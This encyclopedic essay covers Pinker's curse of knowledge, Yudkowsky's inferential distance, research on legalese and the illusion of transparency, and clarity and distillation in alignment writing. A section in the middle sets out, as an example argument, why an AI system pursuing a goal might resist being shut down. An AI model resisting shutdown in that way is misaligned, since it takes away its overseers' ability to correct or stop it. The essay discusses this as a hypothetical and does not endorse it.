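# The Curse of Knowledge and Inferential Distance in Writing about AI Alignment

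## Pinker's curse of knowledge and how it has been tested

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People in the field write for one another, for engineers who work on other problems, and for officials and voters with no technical background. They argue about how well those readers can follow them, which matters because a reader who cannot follow a warning or a proposal cannot check it. The argument often returns to the curse of knowledge, which the psychologist Steven Pinker uses to explain bad expert prose, and to inferential distance, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim being made.

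### Where the idea comes from

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining what it is like for someone else not to know something you know. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber coined the term in 1989, in an experiment described in *Political polarization* (Beattie and Beattie, 2023). Economists had assumed that a trader who knows more than the others can predict what they will do and profit from it. Camerer and his colleagues gave some participants extra information, told them that the rest of the market lacked it, and put real money at stake. The informed participants still invested as though everyone knew what they knew, and lost money, which is why the knowledge counts as a curse. Payment for accuracy and repeated rounds reduced the bias by only half.

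A better-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's doctoral research at Stanford in 1990. Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, listeners named three songs out of 120, or 2.5%, though the tappers had predicted 50%. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, while the listeners heard only knocking. Some psychologists would call this the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how clearly one's meaning comes across, which Pinker treats as a version of the curse of knowledge. Tapping is an extreme case because it removes the melody, but Newton's design has an advantage over several later tests because it compared what the communicators expected with what their listeners understood.

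Psychologists explain the bias in several ways. Beattie and Beattie say that people mistake the ease with which a fact comes to mind for a sign that it is widely known, and that they fail to suppress their own knowledge while estimating someone else's. Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people start from their own view and don't adjust far enough away from it, an account that *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (2018) summarises. Tullis and Feder (2022), who studied how people judge the difficulty of trivia questions for others, think that people weigh whatever cues they have, including whether they can answer the question themselves. On all of these accounts the bias is an error of estimation, so a writer could want very much to be understood and still misjudge what the reader knows.

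### Pinker's argument about bad prose

Pinker applied the idea to writing in his style guide *The Sense of Style* and in *Why Academics Stink at Writing* (Pinker, 2014), an essay he adapted from it for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. In the essay, he asks why so much academic prose is impossible to understand when academics work with words and have the job of passing on knowledge. He rejects three common answers before giving his own.

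People outside universities tend to suspect that scholars write obscurely on purpose, to make trivial ideas look impressive. Pinker grants that this happens, but he knows many scholars who do important work, have nothing to hide and still write badly. Academics themselves tend to argue that a specialist subject needs shorthand, since no biologist wants to spell out "transcription factor" at every use. Pinker objects that every day he comes across papers in his own area of psychology that he can't follow. One of them described an experiment in which participants read "assertions whose veracity was either affirmed or denied" by the later appearance of "an assessment word". He eventually concluded that the participants had read sentences, each followed by the word "true" or "false". The plain version is shorter and loses nothing, so the need for shorthand cannot explain the original. A third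 explanation is that journals and university presses insist on ponderous language as proof of seriousness. Pinker calls this a myth, citing Helen Sword, who analysed 500 scholarly articles and found that a healthy minority in every field were gracefully written.

These grounds vary in strength. The "assessment word" example seriously weakens the shorthand defence, at least for sentences of that kind. The case against deliberate obscurity rests on the scholars Pinker knows. Sword's count shows that editors will publish clear articles, but not that authors feel free to write them. A nervous junior researcher may well believe the myth and write accordingly.

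Pinker also thinks much academic prose is defensive for a social reason, which is that its writers aim at "self-presentation" more than communication. He thinks this explains a good deal of their needless hedging, apologizing and announcing what the next section will contain. He adds that universities seldom reward good writing. For Pinker, then, the curse of knowledge is one major cause among several, and evidence for the others does not by itself count against it.

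Pinker uses the curse of knowledge to explain failures that writers neither intend nor notice. Writers leave terms undefined, skip steps that seem too obvious to mention, and omit details of scenes they can picture clearly, because it does not occur to them that readers may need these things. Pinker traces these omissions to two effects of expertise.

Chunking means packing many ideas into a single mental unit that a person can recall by name. The psychologist George Miller called these units chunks, and people use them to get around the limits of short-term memory. An expert who has many chunks can reason quickly about complicated things, but a chunk's name doesn't help a reader who has never formed that chunk. Pinker thinks writers misjudge what readers know partly because, as newcomers to a field, they find that everyone around them already seems to know the terms. After some years, they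 come to assume that every educated person knows them.

Functional fixity explains wording that is obscure even though it contains no jargon. In the classic experiment, people must attach a candle to a wall so that the wax does not drip on the floor, using only a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Most people never find it, because they see the box only as a container for tacks. Pinker claims that experts similarly come to think of the things they study in terms of their function. The psychologist in his example wrote "assessment word" for "true" or "false" because he had included those words for participants to assess a sentence with.

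Another of Pinker's examples comes from a review article that offered the "rabbit illusion" as evidence about conscious perception and described it in terms of a stimulus and "poststimulus events". Pinker had worked in the field for nearly 40 years and had never heard of the illusion, so he looked it up. If someone taps you on the wrist, then the elbow, then the shoulder, you feel a string of taps running up your arm like a hopping rabbit. "Poststimulus events", which is not a standard phrase even among cognitive scientists, meant the later taps. Readers who aren't told about the taps can't judge whether they support the article's conclusion about consciousness, so they have to take it on trust.

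Some of the remedies are easy. Writers can replace "murine model" with "rats and mice", spell out abbreviations, give examples, and briefly explain technical terms, as in "Arabidopsis, a flowering mustard plant". But the curse keeps writers from noticing which terms need this treatment, so Pinker recommends showing a draft to a sample of real readers to see if they can follow it, and rereading it after enough time has passed that it no longer feels familiar. The delay probably helps more with clumsy wording than with missing background, since writers forget their sentences sooner than they forget their subject.

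Trying harder to imagine the reader is a weaker remedy, because the writer still relies on the same faulty estimate of what the reader knows. Beattie and Beattie's review of earlier research reports that people who are good at taking others' perspectives show less of the bias, but that telling people to take another's perspective or to concentrate on what others know did not reduce it.

Wieman (2007), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" or Why Intuition About Teaching Often Fails*, reached a similar view from teaching physics. He has met almost no professors who don't care about their students, and he blames the curse for the poor results of their well-meant lectures. He also describes students who could not believe that anyone would hold a certain misconception, although they had voiced it themselves a few months before. If people forget their own confusion that fast, their memories of being a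 beginner are an unreliable guide to what beginners need. Wieman advises measuring what students learn. A test reader gives a writer the same kind of information on a small scale.

### How strong is the bias in adults?

Pinker suggests that adults never quite outgrow the curse of knowledge. He notes that when they predict where someone else will look for a hidden object, their guesses are slightly biased by what they themselves know. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported this bias in 2007. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) described the original design and repeated it on a much larger scale.

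Participants read a story in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another of the four containers and rearranges them, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first, in percentages that added up to 100. Vicki saw none of the changes, so blue is the sensible answer whatever the participant knows. Birch and Bloom told one group that the violin was now in the red container, another that it was in the purple one, and a third only that Denise had moved it to "another container".

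People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container an average probability of 34%, compared with 23% among people who did not know where the violin was. They gave the blue container 59%, compared with 71%. People who knew that the violin was in the purple container showed no significant shift. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults let their own knowledge distort their judgment of what another person thinks when they have a plausible excuse for doing so, in this case the red container's position.

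Each of those groups had only about 50 people. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments, four of them with the original materials, on a total of 3,074 people. They compared results by effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Birch and Bloom's figures for the red container give *d* = 0.47. Across the seven new experiments, *d* was 0.20, and in the largest of them the group averages were about 22% and 17%. With so few participants, the original study would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect that small.

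Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubted that the red-container rating measures self-centred thinking. In one of their experiments, people who knew the violin was in the *purple* container also rated red higher than uninformed people did. So did an extra group whose version of the story had Denise rearrange the containers without any mention of the violin.

They concluded that the effect may be too small to matter much in real life, especially since people in conversation quickly use what they know about each other's beliefs. The violin task is therefore weak evidence that experts cannot judge their readers. The finding seems less damaging to the idea that the curse spoils writing, because the task tells participants exactly what Vicki saw and did not see, whereas a writer has to estimate what a stranger knows and cannot see when that reader is confused. Newton's tappers were closer to the writer's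 position, and their predictions were off by more than 47 percentage points. Doctors explaining an illness are also closer to it, and Beattie and Beattie cite research in which doctors overestimated what their patients knew about medicine. These studies don't establish how far a given expert will misjudge a given reader, and the size of the error clearly varies a great deal with the task.

### Tests on legal prose

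The most direct attempt to test the curse as an explanation of expert prose concerns contracts. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023), in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese*, asked why lawyers write in such a convoluted way. Transblawg's *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), a post on a legal translation blog, lists the five hypotheses they considered:

- The curse of knowledge: lawyers assume that others know as much as they do.
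- Copy-and-paste: lawyers reuse archaic clauses without rewriting them.
- In-group signalling: lawyers want to sound like lawyers to other lawyers.
- "It's just business": obscure contracts protect lawyers' monopoly and justify their fees.
- Complexity of information: the law is too complicated for simple language.

The last two resemble two explanations that Pinker rejects, deliberate obscurity and necessary shorthand. Edward Gibson, the senior author, thought the curse of knowledge was the most likely of the five, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*.

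In earlier work, the team had identified one feature that makes legal texts especially hard to read. Linguists call it center-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another. "The buyer, which term includes any company that the buyer controls, shall pay within thirty days" is a mild case. Readers have to hold "the buyer" in memory until they reach the verb, and they do better when the definition has its own sentence.

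Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that the team's first experiment tested how well 105 US attorneys understood and remembered contract extracts in legalese and in plain English. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the plain versions. In the team's previous study, nonlawyers had recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain versions. In the second experiment, another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better overall, just as enforceable and more likely to win a client's agreement. They also said they would be more likely to hire the person who wrote them.

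The team took the recall scores to refute the curse of knowledge, reasoning that lawyers under the curse would remember both styles equally well. That prediction doesn't follow from Pinker's definition. The curse is an error about what *other people* know, and a recall test doesn't measure what lawyers expect a client to understand. A lawyer might find legalese a little tiring and still badly underestimate how hard it is for a layperson. The scores are consistent with this, since lawyers reading legalese remembered about as much as nonlawyers reading plain English. A lawyer who judged a contract by personal experience would therefore think it easier for a layperson than it is.

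The participants were also reading contracts that somebody else had drafted. Pinker's argument begins with an expert who cannot follow a colleague's methods section, so he would expect expert readers to struggle. The recall scores count against a stronger claim, that lawyers write legalese because it has become as easy for them as plain English. The ratings are harder to reconcile with the curse than the recall scores are, because lawyers who think a client is more likely to sign the plain version have at least some idea of what clients want.

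Ken Adams, who trains lawyers in contract drafting, made a similar complaint about how the concept is used. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (2023), he points out that a person under the curse misreads the audience but doesn't necessarily think the usual style is the clearest one available. He adds that some lawyers may never have considered writing differently until the experiment showed them an alternative.

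Adams's other main objection is to the materials. The legalese extract contained "inter se" and "scienter". When he searched the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, he found "inter se" in 21 and "scienter" in 13, while "hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000. A lawyer could easily reject such unusual prose and still prefer ordinary contract language. The extract also had no phrases like "indemnify and hold harmless", which many lawyers would hesitate to give up because they believe the words have legal effect. Adams was judging from the one pair of extracts printed in the article. If the rest were similar, both experiments may overstate how much lawyers dislike the contracts they actually use.

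The team thought copy-and-paste was the only one of the five hypotheses to survive, but they reached it by elimination, since neither experiment had lawyers write anything. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 American adults to write laws against crimes such as arson and bribery, and stories about people who commit them. In half of the trials, participants had all the details from the start. In the other half, they wrote a first draft from a shorter brief and then revised it to fit in more details, which tested whether convoluted sentences build up through editing. Center-embedded clauses appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories. Editing made no significant difference.

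Stories are very different from laws, so a second experiment, with 80 people, compared laws with explanations of laws, which are more similar. Participants either wrote a law or played a tour guide explaining such a law to foreign visitors. The figures were 54.6% for the laws and 25.7% for the explanations.

These writers had no legal expertise, and they wrote more simply when they had tourists in mind. So convoluted prose can arise without the curse of knowledge, when writers adopt the style that a genre seems to require. The team argues that people use unusual sentence structure to mark a law as authoritative, much as they use rhyme to mark a magic spell. In *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, Adams counters that participants more probably imitated the bloated legal prose they had seen all their lives, and that laws need more constrained language than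 stories or descriptions do. He also doubts that individual attitudes matter much, because organisations resist changing their standard contracts even when their lawyers are willing. None of these explanations depends on a writer misjudging what the reader knows.

It is unclear how far this carries over to research papers. Martínez and colleagues also counted center-embedded clauses in US federal law and six other kinds of English, including academic writing, and found several times as many in the laws as in any of the others. Pinker's examples are obscure for a different reason. The sentence about the "assessment word" has no center-embedded clause, and a reader can parse it without much trouble, but its author never said which words he meant.

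## Yudkowsky's argument about inferential distance

Once a reader learns that the "assessment word" was "true" or "false", the sentence makes sense, because everyone knows what those words mean. Other gaps are harder to fill because the missing explanation may depend on an idea the reader has never met, which depends on another. An inferential step is a new concept or inference that a listener must accept before the next one makes sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that both explainers and listeners expect far too few of these steps. He argued this in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a short post from 22 October 2007 that is now on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

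### From hunter-gatherers to biologists

Yudkowsky begins with the conditions in which humans evolved. People lived in bands of at most 200, had no writing, and passed on what they knew by speech and memory. He infers that everyone in a band shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis might have to tell the others where it was, but never what an oasis was or why they should drink water. A new claim was therefore about one step away from what listeners already accepted.

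Yudkowsky argues that this shaped how people judged each other. If nobody had specialist knowledge, listeners could assume that anyone who said something with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot. They had no reason to wonder whether the speaker had good evidence from a subject they had never heard of. Speakers could assume that a listener who missed something obvious was stupid or being difficult on purpose. Yudkowsky's last premise is that people still have these expectations, even though scientists now reach conclusions he puts a hundred steps from common knowledge.

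As a result, explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and listeners assume they should be able to see the point in one. Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. That works on a physicist, who has learned from the history of science how much the search for simple theories has achieved. Other people have never found simplicity much help with office politics or a broken car. They find the argument mildly interesting, and think the biologist is arrogant for treating it as decisive. The biologist, who thinks the argument is conclusive, decides that nonscientists are idiots.

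According to LessWrong's wiki page *Inferential Distance*, a physicist could follow the case for evolution without having heard of the theory, but someone with no scientific background might first have to learn what counts as evidence and why some kinds are stronger than others.

Yudkowsky concludes that a speaker has to start from what the audience already accepts and justify every step from there. Speakers should also avoid giving an argument more weight than the audience can yet see is justified. He warns them not to hint that the subject is a dozen steps beyond their listeners, because listeners will find this condescending.

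One commenter doubted the example, arguing that a creationist may understand the biologist and still reply that "God did it" is even simpler. Another answered that bringing in God makes a theory more complicated, however short the sentence is. The creationist and the biologist mean different things by "simple", so a missing concept explains part of the dispute. But a creationist could learn what the biologist means and still believe in creation.

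### The illusion of transparency

Besides evolution, Yudkowsky blames the illusion of transparency, which he had described two days earlier in *Illusion of Transparency* (2007). Writers know what they meant, so their own words seem clear to them when they reread them. Most of his evidence comes from the psychologist Boaz Keysar.

In a 1994 experiment, Keysar's participants read about Mark, who eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". June has no way of knowing how the meal went. Of the participants who had read that it was bad, 59% thought the message was sarcastic and that June would notice. Of those who had read that it was good, only 3% expected her to hear sarcasm.

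Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000), in *Illusory transparency revisited*, got the same result with the same stories, then added versions that left out how the meal had gone. Readers of those versions were just as likely to judge the remark sarcastic as readers who knew the meal was bad. Gerrig and colleagues concluded that private knowledge was not misleading anyone. They think readers assume characters behave cooperatively, in which case Mark wouldn't leave June a message she was bound to misread. In a later commentary, *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?*, they attributed the varying results to demand characteristics, cues that suggest what answer the experimenter wants. The restaurant study is therefore shaky support for Yudkowsky.

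A study of forgotten idioms is closer to the situation of a writer who uses jargon. Keysar and Bridget Bly told one group that "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and another that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought that a listener who had never heard the phrase would be more likely to give it the meaning the group had just learned.

Keysar and Anne Henly went further in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) by comparing what speakers expected with what listeners understood. Speakers read out sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", trying to convey which of the two was on the bicycle. They thought listeners had understood 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. Speakers missed 46% of the misunderstandings, and wrongly suspected one in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood.

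In *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news report, Schonwlad writes that 40 pairs took part and that the researchers had warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous. Schonwlad also reports that speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong nearly half the time, but this reverses the 46% figure, which is the share of failures that speakers took for successes. The other numbers imply that speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong about a quarter of the time.

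Keysar and Henly also played recordings to people who knew the intended meaning but had not spoken the sentences. These overhearers did not overestimate how well the listeners had understood. Knowing the intended meaning was therefore not enough to produce the illusion, which is evidence against treating it as simply a version of the curse of knowledge. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how difficult their words are, and that speakers overestimate their control over the outcome, like people who choose their own lottery numbers.

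More recent work shows that listeners make a similar mistake. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) sat pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back and had one say phrases like "What have you been up to?" while intending one of four meanings, such as suspicion or anger. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers thought the listeners had been right 70% of the time, and listeners thought so 85% of the time. In 61% of the trials, both people believed the listener had understood, and in nearly half of those trials both were wrong. Americans who knew no Chinese then heard the recordings, with the phrases and meanings written in English. They chose correctly 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but believed they had been right 65% of the time.

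Some familiarity with a language seems to make this worse. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) found that Italians overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intention more when they listened to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with the Chinese dialect. Readers who meet everyday words like "goal" or "reward" in writing about AI could similarly understand just enough to feel sure of themselves, although the study didn't test anything like this.

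These experiments support Yudkowsky's view that people on both sides overestimate how well communication has gone. They don't show that people underestimate the number of steps in an argument, because they tested only single ambiguous sentences. Most participants also couldn't ask questions, so Lau and colleagues are more tentative about applying their results to conversation, but they think the results apply directly to letters, emails and lectures.

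Yudkowsky drew on his own experience in two further posts, both from 24 October 2007. In *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, he recalls writing an introduction for elementary school pupils to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It became popular with undergraduates and with professors from other fields, so he advises writers to aim several levels below their intended readers. In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, he warns that feedback can mislead an explainer. One enthusiast kept telling people that Bayes's theorem was "the secret of the universe", but turned out to confuse the chance that a yellow fruit is a banana with the chance that a banana is yellow.

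### Counting the steps to a claim about shutdown

That conversation convinced Yudkowsky that nobody had taken up his ideas about AI because he had skipped their foundations. Take the claim that an AI system might resist being shut down. Suppose the listener thinks of a computer as a machine that follows its programmers' instructions and stops when somebody turns it off. Before the claim sounds reasonable, this person has to accept roughly the following:

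1. Developers don't write out an AI system's behaviour as a list of instructions. They train the system, adjusting it until it performs well, so it may behave in ways that nobody planned.
2. Some systems carry out tasks as well as answering questions. To say that such a system has a goal means only that it picks actions likely to bring about a certain result.
3. If somebody switches the system off halfway, it usually can't finish the task. Avoiding shutdown can therefore be a way of getting the result.
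4. Picking that action takes no consciousness or malice. A chess program protects its king without being afraid of losing it.
5. The system may have the information that its developers want to be able to switch it off, without this having much influence on the actions it picks.

If the speaker leaves out the point about consciousness and malice, the listener will probably supply a human motive for "resist", such as fear of dying or hatred of the people who built the machine. A listener who doesn't believe that computers have feelings will find this absurd and may decide that the speaker has seen too many films. The speaker doesn't know what went wrong and might respond with more evidence that AI systems are becoming powerful, which doesn't answer the objection. Each now has a reason to think the other is a fool, as in the story of the biologist.

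The distance depends on the listener. An engineer who trains AI systems already accepts the points about training and goals, and has perhaps three steps left. The whole list supports only a claim about what might happen. Someone who follows every step can still ask how often training produces a system like this, or whether developers could train it to accept being switched off.

### How the idea differs from Pinker's

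A long inferential distance is a problem even for someone who knows exactly what the listener is missing. Pinker's curse of knowledge could explain why the speaker forgot to mention consciousness. But a speaker who remembers all five steps still has to explain them, perhaps in a two-minute conversation, and the listener may lose patience at the second step.

The curse can also cause problems when there is hardly any inferential distance. Newton's tappers chose well-known songs, so their listeners needed no new concepts. Pinker focuses on what a writer fails to notice, whereas Yudkowsky focuses on how long the chain of inference is and what listeners think of a speaker who skips part of it. A confused reader of Pinker's psychology papers blames the prose or gives up. Yudkowsky's listener decides that the speaker is arrogant or mad, and may then be less willing to hear the missing steps.

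LessWrong users connected the two ideas in October 2011, when Jesse Galef posted *Overcoming the Curse of Knowledge* there. Galef described Newton's experiment and praised a list of words, among them "positive" and "error", that mean one thing to scientists and another to the public. Commenters pointed him to Yudkowsky's post. He hadn't come across the term "inferential distance" before, and wondered whether his not knowing it was an example of inferential distance.

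One commenter objected that the public knows words like "error" but uses them in a different sense. If so, the writer only has to choose another word, not explain a chain of ideas. Another commenter argued that the curse of knowledge and the expectation of short inferential distances both come from projecting what is in one's own mind onto the world. The tappers did this with a tune, and people who expect short distances do it with the concepts behind a word. This connects the two problems but doesn't explain the listener's hostility.

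### Does the advice need the evolutionary story?

Yudkowsky cites no anthropological evidence for his account of ancestral life, and commenters found weak points in it. One noted that shamans in some isolated societies train for years, so they presumably know things that they can't quickly explain to everyone else. Evolutionary stories like Yudkowsky's are also easy to make up and hard to test. When another commenter suggested that evolution made children credulous and adults stubborn, someone invented an equally tidy story for the reverse.

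A LessWrong commenter suggested a more ordinary explanation, that people may underestimate how long teaching will take, as they tend to with other jobs. The commenter also wondered whether the expectation of short inferential distances depends on experience, so that people who have spent their lives among others with similar beliefs would be the worst affected. Planning error would account for explainers who allow too little time, but it explains less about listeners, who aren't planning anything.

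Most of the practical advice holds whichever explanation is right. An argument that starts from premises the audience doesn't hold will fail to persuade them. The advice to aim lower depends only on explainers overestimating how well they are doing, and Keysar's work supports that better than Yudkowsky's account of the ancestral environment does. The claim that listeners take an unsupported statement as a sign of dishonesty or stupidity has weaker support. As another commenter observed, people often accept claims far removed from their own experience, from both scientists and frauds.

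### Telling distance from disagreement

Researchers have no agreed way to measure inferential distance, because an explanation can be divided into steps in many ways. The point about training, for example, could become three. Researchers could avoid this problem by having people explain a subject and predict how their listeners will score on a comprehension test. Comparing the predictions with the actual scores would show whether explainers are overconfident, and whether they become more so as the subject gets further from what listeners know.

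Without a way to measure inferential distance, a speaker can blame it for any disagreement. Some readers of Yudkowsky's posts have drawn the lesson that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or sounds ridiculous, listeners should suspect distance before they suspect a flaw. This is sensible advice for a student reading a physics textbook, because many people who know all the steps have checked them, but it is much riskier with a new theory that few outsiders have examined. One commenter pointed out that trusting people whose reasoning you can't follow makes you easy to fool, and another pointed out that ideas are often hard to explain because they are nonsense.

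Long chains of inference deserve some suspicion. If each inference has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, a chain of five is right 59% of the time and a chain of ten only 35%. This doesn't apply to every step in an explanation. Defining "goal" in the shutdown argument, for example, takes time but doesn't make the conclusion less likely. A conclusion that rests on several independent lines of evidence, as evolution does, can also still be well supported if one of them is mistaken.

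A speaker who blames an objection on inferential distance should at least be able to name the missing steps and supply them. If distance was the cause, the objection should then disappear or change. If the listener can apply the argument correctly to a new case and still rejects one of its steps, the two disagree about that step. Repeating the argument back is not enough to show understanding, as Yudkowsky learned from the enthusiast who mixed up his fruit. It also helps to check whether experts dispute the same step, because a newcomer's ignorance can't explain their disagreement.

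Critics of Yudkowsky's own views on AI have run into this problem. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that insiders in small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop a language that sceptics don't bother to learn, so the sceptics' objections stay general. It notes the same complaint about optimists in the debate over AI, and sets out to answer Yudkowsky's specific arguments. Inferential distance is a poor explanation for objections that address his arguments in this way.

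It isn't always clear which arguments a critic needs to learn. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people who fear disaster from AI offer no standard argument or single shared text to respond to. Researchers can reasonably worry about AI for different reasons, but a critic who answers one argument may then be told that the real argument is a different one. Numbering the steps of an argument, as in the shutdown example, at least lets a critic say which step is wrong.

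## Clearer writing and distillation within alignment research

Alignment researchers also have trouble understanding one another. Nicholas Kross made this point in April 2023 in *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, a LessWrong post addressed only to people in the field. Kross had just read a complaint about how Yudkowsky communicates, and noticed that it didn't specify what he was doing wrong. According to a later reply to someone who asked for details, Yudkowsky's sentences changed meaning if a listener parsed them slightly wrong, and he then blamed the listener.

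### Kross's case for spelling out every step

Kross argues that alignment researchers, unlike biologists, have no common set of assumptions. Biologists can tell a newcomer who thinks God created animals fully formed to read a textbook, but alignment researchers disagree about the basics even when they have read the same series of posts by Yudkowsky. Kross concludes that writers face "inferential gaps", another name for inferential distance, with their colleagues as well as with the public.

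Kross advises writers to write down the steps they skip in their own heads, explain each concept in several ways, link to pages that set out their assumptions, and number any word they use in two senses, as in "apple1 is not apple2". They should do all this "to the point of self-parody". Kross also recommends Pinker's *The Sense of Style*, but wants writers to sacrifice beauty for clarity.

When researchers lack common assumptions, writers have good reason to state their own. They have less reason to write at length, because colleagues who accept most of the steps must then read them all to find the one they doubt. Some commenters objected that few people read a long post carefully, so writing clearly often means writing less. Another had seen researchers answer a criticism by saying that it missed their point, and suggested that writers state explicitly what they don't mean, which may take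 only a sentence.

One reader, who teaches college freshmen, thought Kross's post was clearer than most on LessWrong but still found it "a slog". When Kross asked which parts were difficult, the reader listed "inferential gaps", "general intelligence factor g", "object-level thing" and "opinion-structure". Kross obviously wanted people to understand the post, so the curse of knowledge explains the undefined terms better than indifference does. The reader also suggested that when a commenter asks what a term means, the author should edit the post to define it.

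In May 2023, Kross added a note admitting that the post had its own problems with clarity. Kross also conceded that unclear writing doesn't make an idea false, and that clarity matters less in small groups whose members already share assumptions. In October, Kross added another note for people with half-formed ideas, whom the original post had ignored, and suggested that they try them out on a chat server or send a draft to a friend.

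### What an explanation costs

Kross made the concession about small groups in reply to a commenter who complained that Kross had ignored how much effort careful writing takes. The commenter argued that researchers can often save effort by addressing only people who accept their rough premises, or by talking to a few colleagues in person. Other people will then struggle to engage with the work, but the commenter thought this was often a reasonable tradeoff.

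In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) give a simple model for judging whether a clearer explanation is worth the effort. Research debt is their name for the work of explaining and digesting ideas that a field has left undone. A writer puts effort *a* into an explanation once, and each of its *N* readers needs effort *b* to understand it, so the total effort is *a* + *bN*. Writing more carefully raises *a* and lowers *b*, and lowering *b* matters more when there are more readers. Chris Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total.

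Olah and Carter also apply the formula to a group of *N* researchers trying to understand one another. Each of them writes one explanation and reads everybody else's, so the effort per person is roughly *a* + *bN*. As the group grows, each person spends no more time writing but more time reading. At some point nobody can keep up, and people retreat into narrower specialties.

Suppose an author could spend 20 extra hours on a paper and save each reader 5 minutes. The extra work saves time overall only if the paper has more than 240 readers. With 400 readers, it saves them about 33 hours in total, but with 20 readers, it saves less than 2 hours. On these figures, the commenter is right about writing for a few like-minded colleagues.

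But five minutes is a modest saving. In *JargonBot Beta Test* (2024), a member of the LessWrong team who picks posts to recommend says that working through an important technical post is "like a 5-10 hour job". If 20 extra hours of writing saved each reader even one of those hours, 20 readers would justify the effort. Readers who share the author's premises will probably save less time than readers from a neighbouring specialty.

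The model also measures only the time people spend. Someone who gives up on a paper after a minute adds almost nothing to the total, so the total can be low even for an unreadable paper. Several people who replied to Kross were worried about these lost readers. One quoted the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who hopes that work on AI risk will attract the wider machine learning community and doesn't think the people now doing it can succeed alone. Another pointed out that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone will eventually have to communicate that to everyone.

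The author puts in the extra 20 hours, but readers get the benefit. So an author can know exactly what readers need, agree that it would be worth providing, and still have little reason to provide it.

### Wentworth's call for distillers

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in *Call For Distillers* (2022) that other people could explain research when explaining it takes authors too long. Distillation, in Olah and Carter's sense, means reworking research to make it easier to understand.

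Wentworth used his own work as an example. He had argued that two ways of defining abstractions, as redundant information and as information relevant at a distance, are equivalent. Explaining this decently took so much work that he didn't publish it until about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics. Even then, he didn't think the explanation was all that good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

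Wentworth describes two distillation jobs. An independent distiller takes published research, works out what it is for, and writes it up with new examples and the intuition behind the mathematics. His example is Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu did with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. This saves the researchers time, and the adjunct's examples may speed up the research itself. In both jobs, the distiller has to be able to invent examples while reading a mathematical argument, and to put in most of the effort to close the gap between researcher and reader.

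The curse of knowledge doesn't explain Wentworth's difficulty very well. He knew that readers needed an explanation, worked hard on one, and could say what was still missing. He was short of time and had other priorities. In the comments he ranked the work of his that he wanted distilled and said the target audience was "everyone except me". He declined to offer money for the distillations because he didn't want the overhead.

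Olah and Carter mostly blame a lack of support and reward. In their experience, good researchers don't find it worthwhile to divert energy from new results. Many other people would like to distil research but have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, because the field doesn't treat their work as a real contribution. Olah and Carter accept that some researchers want their work to look difficult, but doubt that this is the main cause.

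Distillers can even risk their reputations. One person who replied to Wentworth had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of aging in livelier language, crediting the original author. When they described the project on a Reddit forum for academics, several academics there called it plagiarism or stealing, perhaps partly because they took "publish" to mean publishing in a journal. Another commenter thought that a sentence of credit at the top would satisfy almost any academic. Simple writing may also make an author seem less expert. A commenter on Kross's post suggested that it suits Richard Feynman because everyone knows he was an expert, while an unknown author who wrote the same way might come across as a good schoolteacher.

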